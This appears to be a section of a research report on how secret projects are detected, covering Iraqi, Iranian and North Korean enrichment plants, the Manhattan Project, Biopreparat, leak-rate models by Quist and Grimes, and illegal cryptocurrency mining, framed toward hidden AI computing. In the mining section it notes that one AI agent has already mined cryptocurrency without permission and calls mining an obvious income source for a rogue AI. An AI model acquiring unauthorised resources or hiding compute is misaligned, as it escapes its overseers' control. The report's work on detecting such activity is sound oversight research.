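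The second team spent late June chasing those discs. Guards at one military base refused to let the inspectors in, and when they relented three days later, the equipment was gone. On June 28 the team arrived at another base without notice. While guards argued with the team at the gate, some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the base and photographed the convoy, which was carrying parts of the separators, while Iraqi security men shot at them. On July 7 Iraq declared its enrichment programs and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

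Confirmation therefore came about nine years after the work began. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Unusually, the response came before confirmation, because aircraft had wrecked the plant months before anyone identified it. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, outsiders would have had to work out what Tarmiya was within those 18 to 30 months, and they had shown little sign of being close to it.

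### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's member states responded by widening what inspectors could ask about. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections and asked states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state can choose to add to its existing safeguards.

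A state that adopts the protocol has to describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to workshops that make centrifuge parts, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Under these rules, inspectors could have visited the three quarters of the Tuwaitha site that they never saw. The agency also began to accept tips from intelligence services.

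The protocol is in force in more than 140 states, but inspectors still need a reason to visit an ordinary-looking building far from any nuclear site. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that inspectors could verify declared stocks and sites with high confidence, but that secret production remained possible. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it for two periods without ratifying it. North Korea never joined.

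### Natanz

Iran received its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987. Around 2000 or 2001, it began building a large enrichment complex near the town of Natanz, with underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. The complex was much larger than the small plant in Kemp's argument, and satellites could photograph the excavation for its halls.

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, said at a press conference in Washington that Iran had a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group said the site was for producing nuclear fuel but did not identify it as a centrifuge plant. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research organization, published satellite images of the site and concluded that it was probably for enriching uranium.

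Who found Natanz first is still in dispute. Habib wrote that the opposition group had to identify the location, and Wood and colleagues credit non-government sources with first revealing Iran's program. In 2006, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis disputed the group's claim to the discovery, saying that American intelligence was already following the site and had told the IAEA about it before the press conference. The two versions are partly compatible, since the group could have been the first to tell the public even if American intelligence already knew. Lewis's version also fits the size of the excavation, but without the intelligence agencies' files nobody can say when they first understood what the site was.

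Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003. Over the following months they found particles of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. Iran also admitted to enrichment tests in 1999 and 2002 that it should have reported. The sampling methods that the IAEA had adopted after Iraq worked well here once inspectors knew which site to inspect.

### Fordow

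Fordow was closer to the kind of plant that worried Kemp. Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges in some 3,000 square meters. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had known about it for some time.

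American officials said they had watched the site for several years and were confident of its purpose by early 2009. Leon Panetta, then CIA director, told *Time* magazine that tunneling had drawn attention in 2006 and that Iran later moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, a clear sign that the site was important. Syria had not placed such a battery at Al Kibar.

Iran told the IAEA that it had decided in 2007 to build the Fordow plant. The agency replied that commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Better evidence came from Iran's nuclear archive, much of which Israeli agents stole from a warehouse in Tehran in January 2018. An image in the archive dates the tunnels to 2004 or earlier. The documents link Fordow to the nuclear weapons program that Iran ran until 2003, and indicate that the plant was originally meant to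 make uranium for bombs.

| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Centrifuge program from 1987; date of the decision to build here unclear | By about 2003, judging by the archive |
| Construction | From about 2000 or 2001 | From 2004 or earlier |
| Private knowledge | Disputed; before August 2002 by Lewis's account | Suspicion in 2006, high confidence by early 2009 |
| Public exposure | August 2002 | September 2009 |
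| Operation | First full set of linked centrifuges in April 2006 | December 2011 |

The archive puts the start of Fordow in 2004, rather than 2007 as Iran had said. American agencies therefore took about five years to become confident about the plant, instead of the less than two years implied by Iran's date. This correction was possible only because Israel obtained the files. Historians have nothing similar for most secret projects, so some of the other short detection lags may also be underestimates.

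Natanz and Fordow both became public years before they began operating. Foreign governments had time to negotiate and impose sanctions. Iran suspended enrichment for a period after Natanz was exposed, but those governments did not end the program. Israel and the United States bombed both plants in June 2025, more than 15 years after Fordow was exposed.

### Iran's missing uranium

Before those attacks, inspectors knew where Iran's declared enriched uranium was, but they have not been able to check since. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent as of June 13, 2025. By Iran Watch's assumptions, that would be enough for about 13 weapons if enriched further. The IAEA said in September 2026 that it could not establish the stockpile's current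 size, composition or location.

The IAEA has also been unable to locate a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to see it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan that was among the bombing targets.

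*Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) describes another tunnel complex, under Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz, which was still under construction and had not been visibly attacked in June 2025. Iran said in 2020 that it would assemble centrifuges there, but Albright and colleagues thought the complex was large enough for an enrichment plant as well. Iran has never explained a second set of tunnels beside it, which dates from 2007. Satellite images showed new walls and entrances in detail, but Albright and colleagues had to guess at what was inside. Their assessment predates further strikes on Iran in early 2026. In June of that year, the IAEA (2026) said the conflict had also harmed the safeguards system.

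The missing stock matters because it would shorten the time a secret plant had to stay hidden. Iran Watch calculated that a plant with 1,044 centrifuges would need about four years and two months to make the material for five weapons from natural uranium, but 45 days if it started with uranium already enriched to 60 percent.

If outsiders found such plants at a constant rate of 0.3 a year, the figure used earlier to illustrate detection rates, they would have a 72 percent chance of discovering the plant before it finished the longer job, but only about a 4 percent chance before it finished the shorter one. These figures leave out the time needed to build the plant and install the machines, when outsiders might also discover it. But Iran could have done some of this work in advance. Inspectors lost the ability to monitor its centrifuge production in early 2021, and Iran Watch estimates that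 if Iran had made 10 percent more machines than it installed, it would have had over 1,300 to spare.

The main counterargument is that Iran's secrets have been leaking for years. Israel's 2025 strikes showed that Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated the nuclear program, and Iran Watch considers this a serious risk for any new secret plant. The detection rate for Iran may therefore be much higher than 0.3 a year, but it would have to be about 5.6 a year to give a 50% chance of finding a plant within 45 days.

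### North Korea's centrifuge halls

The North Korean case best supports Kemp. The United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program in 2002, mainly because of its purchases and contacts with Khan. Six years later, Wood and colleagues could cite reports of highly enriched uranium traces on North Korean documents, but still no evidence of a plant.

North Korea settled the matter in November 2010, when it invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to the Yongbyon nuclear complex and showed him a modern hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The North Koreans told him construction had begun in April 2009, the month they expelled international inspectors. The hall was in a building previously used to make reactor fuel, at the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. Satellites had photographed the building many times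 without revealing the change to the public.

Hecker doubted that anyone could have built and filled the hall so quickly without practice. He and other specialists inferred that North Korea had an earlier centrifuge plant elsewhere. The lag for Yongbyon itself was only about a year and a half, but it is a poor measure of foreign intelligence because North Korea chose to allow the visit. At least eight years passed between the first suspicion of an enrichment program and the confirmation of a plant.

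A candidate for the earlier plant became public in 2018, when Ankit Panda reported in *The Diplomat* that American intelligence believed a large building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had been operating as an enrichment plant since about 2003. Some outside specialists were unconvinced. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued in 2020 that the building's features better suited a workshop for making centrifuge parts. The public evidence at the time was mostly satellite images, which were consistent with either use.

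North Korea again supplied better evidence in September 2024, when its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges. Analysts connected the hall with Kangson. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the IAEA now calls the site an enrichment facility and sees signs that a plant in an annex built in 2024 began operating in January 2026. Heinonen could still be right about the past, because the site could have been a workshop in 2003 and become an enrichment plant by 2024. If American intelligence was right from the start, Kangson ran for about 15 years before the public learned of it.

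The newest plant became known in much the same way. Kim visited a two-story building at Yongbyon in June 2026, and the IAEA identified it as the site's second enrichment plant by comparing official photographs of the visit with satellite images taken during its construction. The building has room for up to 28 cascades, the linked sets of centrifuges that enrich uranium.

North Korea has also been extending the original plant that Hecker saw. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the work was under way from mid-September 2026 and that the exterior was complete by late October. The IAEA could date the work to within weeks because its analysts already knew which building to watch. They cannot see how many centrifuges are going into it because no inspector has been in the country since 2009.

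## Secrets kept by large workforces: the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat

In several of the nuclear cases, detection depended on someone who talked, such as the engineer who fled Iraq in 1991. A large project employs many people who could do the same, which should make it harder to hide. Two of the biggest secret projects of the twentieth century help show how much harder. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, lost its main secrets to Soviet spies but kept them from Germany and Japan. Biopreparat, a Soviet organization that developed germ weapons behind a civilian front, hid its purpose from Western governments for about 15 years.

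### The people who built the bomb

The US Army took over the bomb project in the summer of 1942. Two years later, the project's contractors employed 125,310 people, according to a once-secret personnel report that Wellerstein (2013) examines in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Turnover was high, and workers who left took what they had learned with them. At the Hanford site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workforce left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250.

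The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of U.S. spending on the war, and created whole towns. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* gives their 1945 populations as about 75,000 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the main plants enriched uranium; 15,000 at Richland, which housed workers from Hanford's plutonium reactors; and 6,000 at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs.

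The Army could not hide sites of this size from the neighbors, so it concentrated on hiding their purpose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided the work so that each person learned only what their job required.

### What Moscow learned and Berlin did not

Soviet intelligence knew about British atomic bomb research before the Manhattan Project formally existed. In September 1941 its officers in London told Moscow about the MAUD report, a secret British study that concluded a uranium bomb was feasible. Their source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, although some historians credit the diplomat Donald Maclean. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British project, offered to spy for the Soviets the same year.

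In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He took this as a sign that the research had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Fuchs moved to the United States in late 1943 and to Los Alamos the following summer. At least three other people there passed information to the Soviets: the physicist Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. Another spy, George Koval, worked at Oak Ridge. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

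Even the operators of a secret project may not know whether outsiders have found it. In a 1944 internal history, American officials wrote that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Fuchs did not confess to spying until 1950, and historians publicly identified Seborer only in 2019.

Germany learned very little about the Manhattan Project. Its intelligence services were interested in American atomic research, but an agent they assigned to the subject was a double agent. Some German physicists held in England at first refused to believe that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was atomic. Japan also learned little. In 1943, a panel of physicists advising its navy had concluded that even the United States probably could not build an atomic bomb during the war. After Hiroshima was bombed,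 the Japanese government had to send a physicist to the city to find out what had exploded.

Part of the difference came from the scientists' sympathies. Fuchs and Hall admired the Soviet Union and approached its agents themselves. Many of the project's leading scientists had fled the Nazis or their allies, so Germany had little hope of finding a similar volunteer. Germany and Japan had also decided that nobody could build the bomb in time, which gave them less reason to look for a bomb project. American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq's electromagnetic separators decades later.

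### Leaks that led nowhere

Most leaks from the Manhattan Project were accidental. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to an official history described in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014). In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the terrible energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

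Newspapers also published information about the Manhattan Project. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or atom smashing, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Groves recalled in a memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, that the list of words to avoid also included decoys such as "yttrium." Some major newspaper still broke the rules every couple of weeks, Wellerstein told WQXR, a New York radio station. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico and named J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, as the man in charge.

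German intelligence apparently concluded nothing from these leaks. A reader who already suspected an atomic bomb project could have learned a lot from the Cleveland story, but it did not explain what the city was for. Early satellite images of Dimona and Al Kibar were similarly of little use until someone had a reason to suspect a reactor.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat to develop them. Biopreparat was officially a civilian enterprise that made vaccines and other medical products, and some of its laboratories did make them. By the 1980s it had more than 30,000 employees. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, estimated that the whole Soviet program, including the army's own laboratories, employed about 60,000.

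The best early clue came from one of the army's laboratories, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Émigrés soon reported an explosion or accident at a military site. In March 1980 the United States publicly asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

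Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region, so the meat story could have been true. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government, found it plausible after talking to Soviet doctors in the 1980s. Testing it meant finding out how the victims had caught the disease. Spores in meat infect the gut, while airborne spores infect the lungs. If a cloud of spores had infected the victims, they should also have been downwind of its source.

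Outsiders could not check either point until the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples from the autopsies, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson then led a team that interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where each victim had been. In 1994 the team reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometers south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The strip matched the wind direction on April 2, 1979. President Boris Yeltsin had admitted before the team's report that the military was responsible.

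### Why satellites and the treaty did not settle the matter

American analysts had suspected some Soviet military sites since the 1970s, partly because of satellite images. But an anthrax factory needs fermenters, dryers and cold storage, as a vaccine factory does, and the two look much alike from above. Unlike a nuclear plant, it also needs no rare material that investigators could track. Biopreparat also did real medical work, which made it even harder to tell from the outside what a building was for.

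The treaty did little to expose the program either. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, so no inspectors could ask to see Sverdlovsk or any of Biopreparat's institutes. It also permits work on dangerous germs for protective purposes, which gave the Soviet Union a legal explanation for most of what a visitor might see. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

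Western agencies had suspected a Soviet biological weapons program for years before an insider confirmed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989. He explained that the whole organization was a cover and that the program was about ten times as large as the agencies had thought. They had missed Biopreparat, which ran much of the program. Even a correct reading of the Sverdlovsk outbreak would not have revealed it, since the laboratory responsible belonged to the army.

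American and British leaders privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, to admit the program. In January 1991 a joint team visited four of Biopreparat's sites. It found equipment and practices that made little sense for peaceful research, but its hosts denied everything. Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992 and ordered it to end. Alibek defected to the United States later that year and gave a fuller account.

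The detection lag was about 15 years, from Biopreparat's founding to Pasechnik's defection. There was no useful warning time because, by Alibek's account, one of its plants could by then produce anthrax by the ton.

### Expert guesses about how long secrets last

In late 1969 the Pentagon set up a panel of scientists to study its secrecy rules, including how long it could expect to keep secrets from potential enemies. In its report (Defense Science Board, 1970), the panel guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average. For vital information, it advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year. The panel also said that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, and gave the feasibility of the atomic bomb as an example.

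These figures were opinions, and other experienced people disagreed. *Security Classification of Information*, a history and handbook of American secrecy rules, quotes Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war. Bush thought the claim that no secret lasts long "flies in the face of the facts" and cited a submarine-detection method that had stayed secret for years.

If secrets come out at a constant rate and last five years on average, the detection rate is 0.2 a year. A secret would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting 15 years, as Biopreparat's did. But the Defense Science Board was writing about an open society. It cited the physicist Niels Bohr's view that secrecy works much better in a closed one, and Biopreparat is a good example.

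### Quist's model of spies and careless talk

Arvin Quist, a former research scientist who specialized in the classification of secrets, tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. In *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, he made the probability of deliberate disclosure to a foreign government proportional to the number of people who know the secret:

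P = *k* × *N*

Here *N* is the number of people who know and *k* is the chance that any one of them is a spy. Quist estimated *k* at about 1 in 100,000 from the publicly reported cases of recent decades, and thought the figure might be accurate to within a factor of ten. It is probably too low, because those cases leave out spies who were never caught.

The formula gives the chance that a group includes a spy, but not how soon that spy will act. It also fails for large groups, because it gives a probability of 2 for 200,000 people. It makes more sense to treat *kN* as the expected number of spies. If people become spies independently, the chance of at least one is then 1 − exp(−*kN*).

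Quist thought that careless talk might be a greater danger. *N* people form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs who might discuss their work in a bar or on a train. A thousand people in one town form 499,500 pairs, but ten isolated groups of 100 form only 49,500. Groves divided people up to limit what any one spy could learn, but doing so also reduces the opportunities for gossip.

This part of the model is too uncertain to produce useful predictions. Quist suggested that about 1 in 100 such conversations might include a slip. In a public place, the chance that an outsider would overhear the slip was 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that the outsider would pass it to a foreign government was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If 10,000 workers had a million of these conversations a year, the expected number of damaging leaks would range from one every thousand years to ten a year.

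### Grimes's model of exposure

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, added time to the calculation. David Robert Grimes, a physicist and cancer researcher, wanted to show that supposed plots such as a faked Moon landing would need too many people to stay secret. His model gives the probability that an insider has exposed a secret by time *t*, in years, as

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

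Here *p* is the chance that one person exposes the secret in a year, by accident or on purpose. The formula has the same form as the one for the detection rate *h*, with φ in place of *h*.

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke. For PRISM, he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000 and a period of six years, which gave 4.09 in a million a year. Tuskegee gave almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people, gave 245 in a million, about 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest figure because it favors the conspirators.

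The table works both models for three sizes of group. The ranges for Quist's model reflect his factor of ten in each direction.

| People who know | Quist: chance of at least one spy | Grimes: chance of exposure within 5 years | Grimes: median time to exposure | Median at Grimes's highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (0.01 to 1%) | 0.2% | 1,700 years | 29 years |
| 10,000 | 10% (1 to 63%) | 18% | 17 years | 9 months |
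| 100,000 | 63% (10 to nearly 100%) | 81% | 2 years | 8 months |

### Criticisms of Grimes's estimate

Much of the published criticism concerns the data. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that only hundreds of people, or even tens, might have known about PRISM, rather than the agency's whole staff. If 300 people knew, the same method would give a leak rate 100 times as high. Grimes knew he was probably overcounting, and did so deliberately to keep his estimate of *p* low.

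Selection bias works in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that a sample of exposed secrets cannot show how many others survived. Grimes conceded that this might make the estimate too high but thought the generous head counts more than made up for it, which is hard to verify.

Hagen also questions the assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. People often ignore or disbelieve a leak, as many did with the émigrés' reports from Sverdlovsk. A secret may also need to last only until the project reaches its goal. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen discusses, adds that the whistleblowers in all three scandals discovered the wrongdoing without taking part in it, so the cases don't measure how often conspirators talk.

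In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) noted that Grimes had also mistakenly used a formula for a constant rate where the number of conspirators was falling. Some of his curves therefore showed the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed going down over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*. The error did not affect the results for groups of constant size, including those in the table.

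Another problem, which does affect large groups, is that the result depends on the unit of time. Because φ cannot exceed 1, a calculation in years can never give a median time to exposure shorter than about eight months, however many people know. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, converted the same leak rate to weeks and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees would have an even chance of exposure within 11 weeks. With the rate in years, the formula gives about 37 weeks. Replacing φ with *pN* would remove the problem. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, this would hardly change the results for groups of 10,000 or fewer, but at his highest rate the median for 10,000 people would fall from nine months to about three.

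### The models and the two cases

Both models depend on the number of people who knew the secret, which is unclear for both projects. The table uses a high figure based on the workforce and, purely for illustration, a lower figure of 10,000. It uses durations of three years for the Manhattan Project and 15 for Biopreparat.

| Case | People who knew | Quist: expected spies | Grimes: chance of exposure |
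|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak workforce | 125,000 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Manhattan Project, lower figure | 10,000 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Biopreparat, all employees | 30,000 | 0.3 | 82% |
| Biopreparat, lower figure | 10,000 | 0.1 | 45% |

Quist's rate is too low for the Manhattan Project. Four of the five spies named above were at Los Alamos, a town of 6,000. That is about one spy per 1,500 people, more than 60 times Quist's rate. The comparison is rough because the population included families and left out people who had moved away, but neither correction is likely to close such a large gap. Applying Quist's rate to all 485,000 people who worked on the project does give about five spies, but most of those people had no important secret to give away.

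Grimes's model gives a single answer about whether a secret was kept, but the answer for this project depends on whom it was kept from. The American public did not learn the secret before Hiroshima, Germany never learned it, and the Soviet Union had learned of the bomb effort before the Army took over. The 1,500 leak investigations also count against the assumption that one leak exposes everything. Even on a generous estimate of 300,000 person-years of work, they come to one case a year for every 200 workers. That is over a thousand times Grimes's leak rate, and almost none of these leaks had any consequences.

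The model fits Biopreparat better. Applying Grimes's method to its 15 years of secrecy gives a leak rate of 1.6 in a million a year if 30,000 people knew and 4.7 in a million if 10,000 did. These figures are close to the estimates from PRISM and Tuskegee. The FBI figure is much too high for this case, since at that rate 10,000 insiders would have had only about one chance in a million of keeping the secret that long. Still, Biopreparat's secret also came out, so selection bias affects this estimate too.

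The leak rate seems to depend heavily on whom an insider wants to tell and is able to reach. A Los Alamos physicist who sympathized with Moscow could meet a Soviet courier on a trip to town. A Soviet scientist who wanted to warn the West, by contrast, was watched by the security police and could rarely travel abroad; Pasechnik defected on one of the few trips he was allowed. Applying either model to a new project therefore requires estimating its insiders' loyalties and freedom of movement as well as their number. For a project with no human insiders, both formulas give a zero chance of a leak.

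## Illegal cryptocurrency mining

An illegal cryptocurrency mine needs very few workers, whereas Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees who might have exposed it. In July 2026, police in the Malaysian state of Johor seized 71 mining machines in raids on four premises and arrested three men, a manager and two technicians, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). Because so few insiders could talk, these sites are mostly exposed by their electricity use, heat and noise.

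Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies keep their records through mining. Computers compete to solve a puzzle by guessing numbers. The first to succeed adds a batch of transactions, called a block, to a shared public ledger, and its owner receives new coins. A specialized mining machine draws about 3 kilowatts and needs little besides power, cooling and an internet connection. Because miners have no customers to serve or goods to ship, they can operate in any building that meets those needs. Profit depends heavily on the price of power, so miners seek out subsidized electricity and sometimes steal power.

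Malaysian police seize about 25 machines in an average raid, which together would draw about 75 kilowatts, as much as 75 H100-equivalents. This small scale makes illegal mines the closest historical match for a computing project split among many small hidden sites, although miners who hijack other people's computers don't need a site of their own. Mining would also be an obvious source of income for a rogue AI, and one AI agent has already mined cryptocurrency without permission.

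### What the public total reveals

Outsiders can detect that hidden mining exists somewhere (aggregate detection) or find a particular mine (site detection). Aggregate detection is unusually easy for Bitcoin because anyone can calculate how much computing the whole network is doing.

The puzzle's difficulty is public, and the network resets it about every two weeks so that miners find a block every ten minutes on average. A puzzle of difficulty *D* takes about *D* × 2³² guesses. If blocks arrive every *T* seconds on average, the total computing rate, or hashrate, is

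hashrate = *D* × 2³² / *T*

*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts the total at about 940 exahashes per second (EH/s) in the third quarter of 2026. An exahash is a billion billion guesses. With blocks ten minutes apart, that rate corresponds to a difficulty of about 131 trillion.

The calculation is noisy over short periods because blocks arrive at random. About 144 arrive in a day, so an estimate from one day's blocks is typically off by about 8 percent, and one from a week's blocks by about 3 percent. A site with 25 modern machines might contribute 0.005 EH/s, or five millionths of the total, which is too little to detect this way.

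The total also does not show where the machines are or whether they are legal. Philpot estimates that Venezuela's hashrate rose by about a fifth between March and June 2026, although the government reaffirmed its ban on mining in May. The state apparently runs most of the country's mines, so the rise may not reflect defiance of the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, can only estimate upper and lower bounds on the network's electricity use, because it does not know which machines miners use.

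AI computing has no public total of this kind. The nearest equivalent is a count of the chips that manufacturers have sold.

### China after the 2021 ban

China had 69.3 percent of Bitcoin mining in early 2020, according to a Cambridge estimate quoted in Fortune (2021). The government banned mining in June 2021. The network's hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on June 27 and took until December to recover to 194 EH/s, nearly its old level. Much of China's mining therefore stopped, at least until the machines could restart elsewhere.

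It is harder to tell what happened to the rest. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reported that China's measured share fell to about zero in July and August 2021, then rose to 22 percent in September. The table gives these estimates and more recent ones from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor.

| Period | China's estimated share | Estimated hashrate in China |
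|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | About 0 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s |
| October 2025 | 14% | 145 EH/s |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s |

The Cambridge researchers thought it unlikely that miners had found or built so many hidden sites in a month. Their method of estimating locations offers a better explanation. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share out the rewards. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few pools recorded their members' internet addresses, added up the computing power in each country and sent the totals to Cambridge. These pools accounted for 32 to 38 percent of the network, and the researchers assumed that the rest was spread across countries in the same way.

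A miner can defeat this method by connecting through a server in another country. The map showed 3 percent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. They concluded that many Chinese miners had probably kept working through the ban behind foreign servers, then switched to Chinese servers when they felt safer. Using a distant server reduces miners' income somewhat, because a block that arrives late may earn nothing.

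The published figures support this account. They imply that the worldwide hashrate rose from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 EH/s in September, an increase of 16 EH/s, while China's measured hashrate rose by 30 EH/s. Even if all the worldwide growth was in China, it would explain only a little over half of China's apparent increase. Mines in other countries could have happened to shut down that month, but it is more likely that the map had been placing some Chinese machines outside China.

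Cambridge published the false figure of zero for July and August in October 2021, and it stood until the September figure came out in May 2022, 11 months after the ban. CNBC had reported on China's underground miners in December 2021, five months before the Cambridge data showed them.

The Cambridge map stops in January 2022. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes a broader method that combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software that runs on them. The data firm CryptoQuant estimated in late 2025 that 15 to 20 percent of the world's mining capacity was in China, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). Reuters also reported that Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 30.3 percent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 percent in 2022. A foreign server can't distort sales records, so they are useful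 independent evidence that the mining is real.

None of this shows where the mines are. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) says that people in the supply chain repeatedly named Xinjiang, a region of 1.6 million square kilometers in China's far west, as the location, but that it could not verify this.

### A shutdown that outsiders misread

In December 2025 Bitcoin's hashrate suddenly dropped. A former co-chair of Canaan wrote on X that it had fallen by about 100 EH/s and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. Blockspace's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* cited an anonymous industry source who gave the same hashrate figure.

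TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked the claim against reports from individual pools. The steepest falls, about 200 EH/s in all, were at two pools that mostly serve North America, where a cold snap had led to power cuts for miners. Pools of Chinese origin had lost about 100 EH/s, but they have members around the world and most recovered within days. Of these, only SpiderPool was still well down on December 18, by about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag took that 20 EH/s as the more realistic measure of the lasting effect in Xinjiang.

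The true number of machines that shut down could still have been larger. Some miners may have switched off while inspectors were nearby and restarted when they left, which would appear in the pool data only as a brief dip. But the episode shows how aggregate figures can mislead, because people who already expected a crackdown attributed a fall in the worldwide total to China when much of it came from American weather.

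Mine operators' social media posts seem to have drawn the inspectors to Xinjiang. Blockspace's source said the government had investigated operators who were promoting their mines on TikTok and Rednote, a Chinese social network. TheEnergyMag adds that officials had apparently tolerated remote mines as long as they attracted little attention.

That toleration limits what China's experience can show about how well mines can be hidden. At the ratio of power to computing in Blockspace's report, 115 EH/s would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, as much as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Power companies and local governments very likely noticed a load that large, especially since some of them had surplus electricity to sell. One miner told Reuters that Xinjiang has a lot of energy it cannot send elsewhere, "so you consume it in the form of crypto mining." The people who could have closed these mines often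 had little reason to, though foreign analysts may have been unable to find many of them.

### How Malaysia finds mines

Malaysia has the best official figures on individual sites. Between 2020 and August 2025, authorities found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining, which cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad, 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), according to Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025). Separate figures for police raids show 3,049 raids, 75,578 machines seized and 629 arrests from 2022 to May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The campaign targets electricity theft, so neither set of figures includes miners who pay for their electricity.

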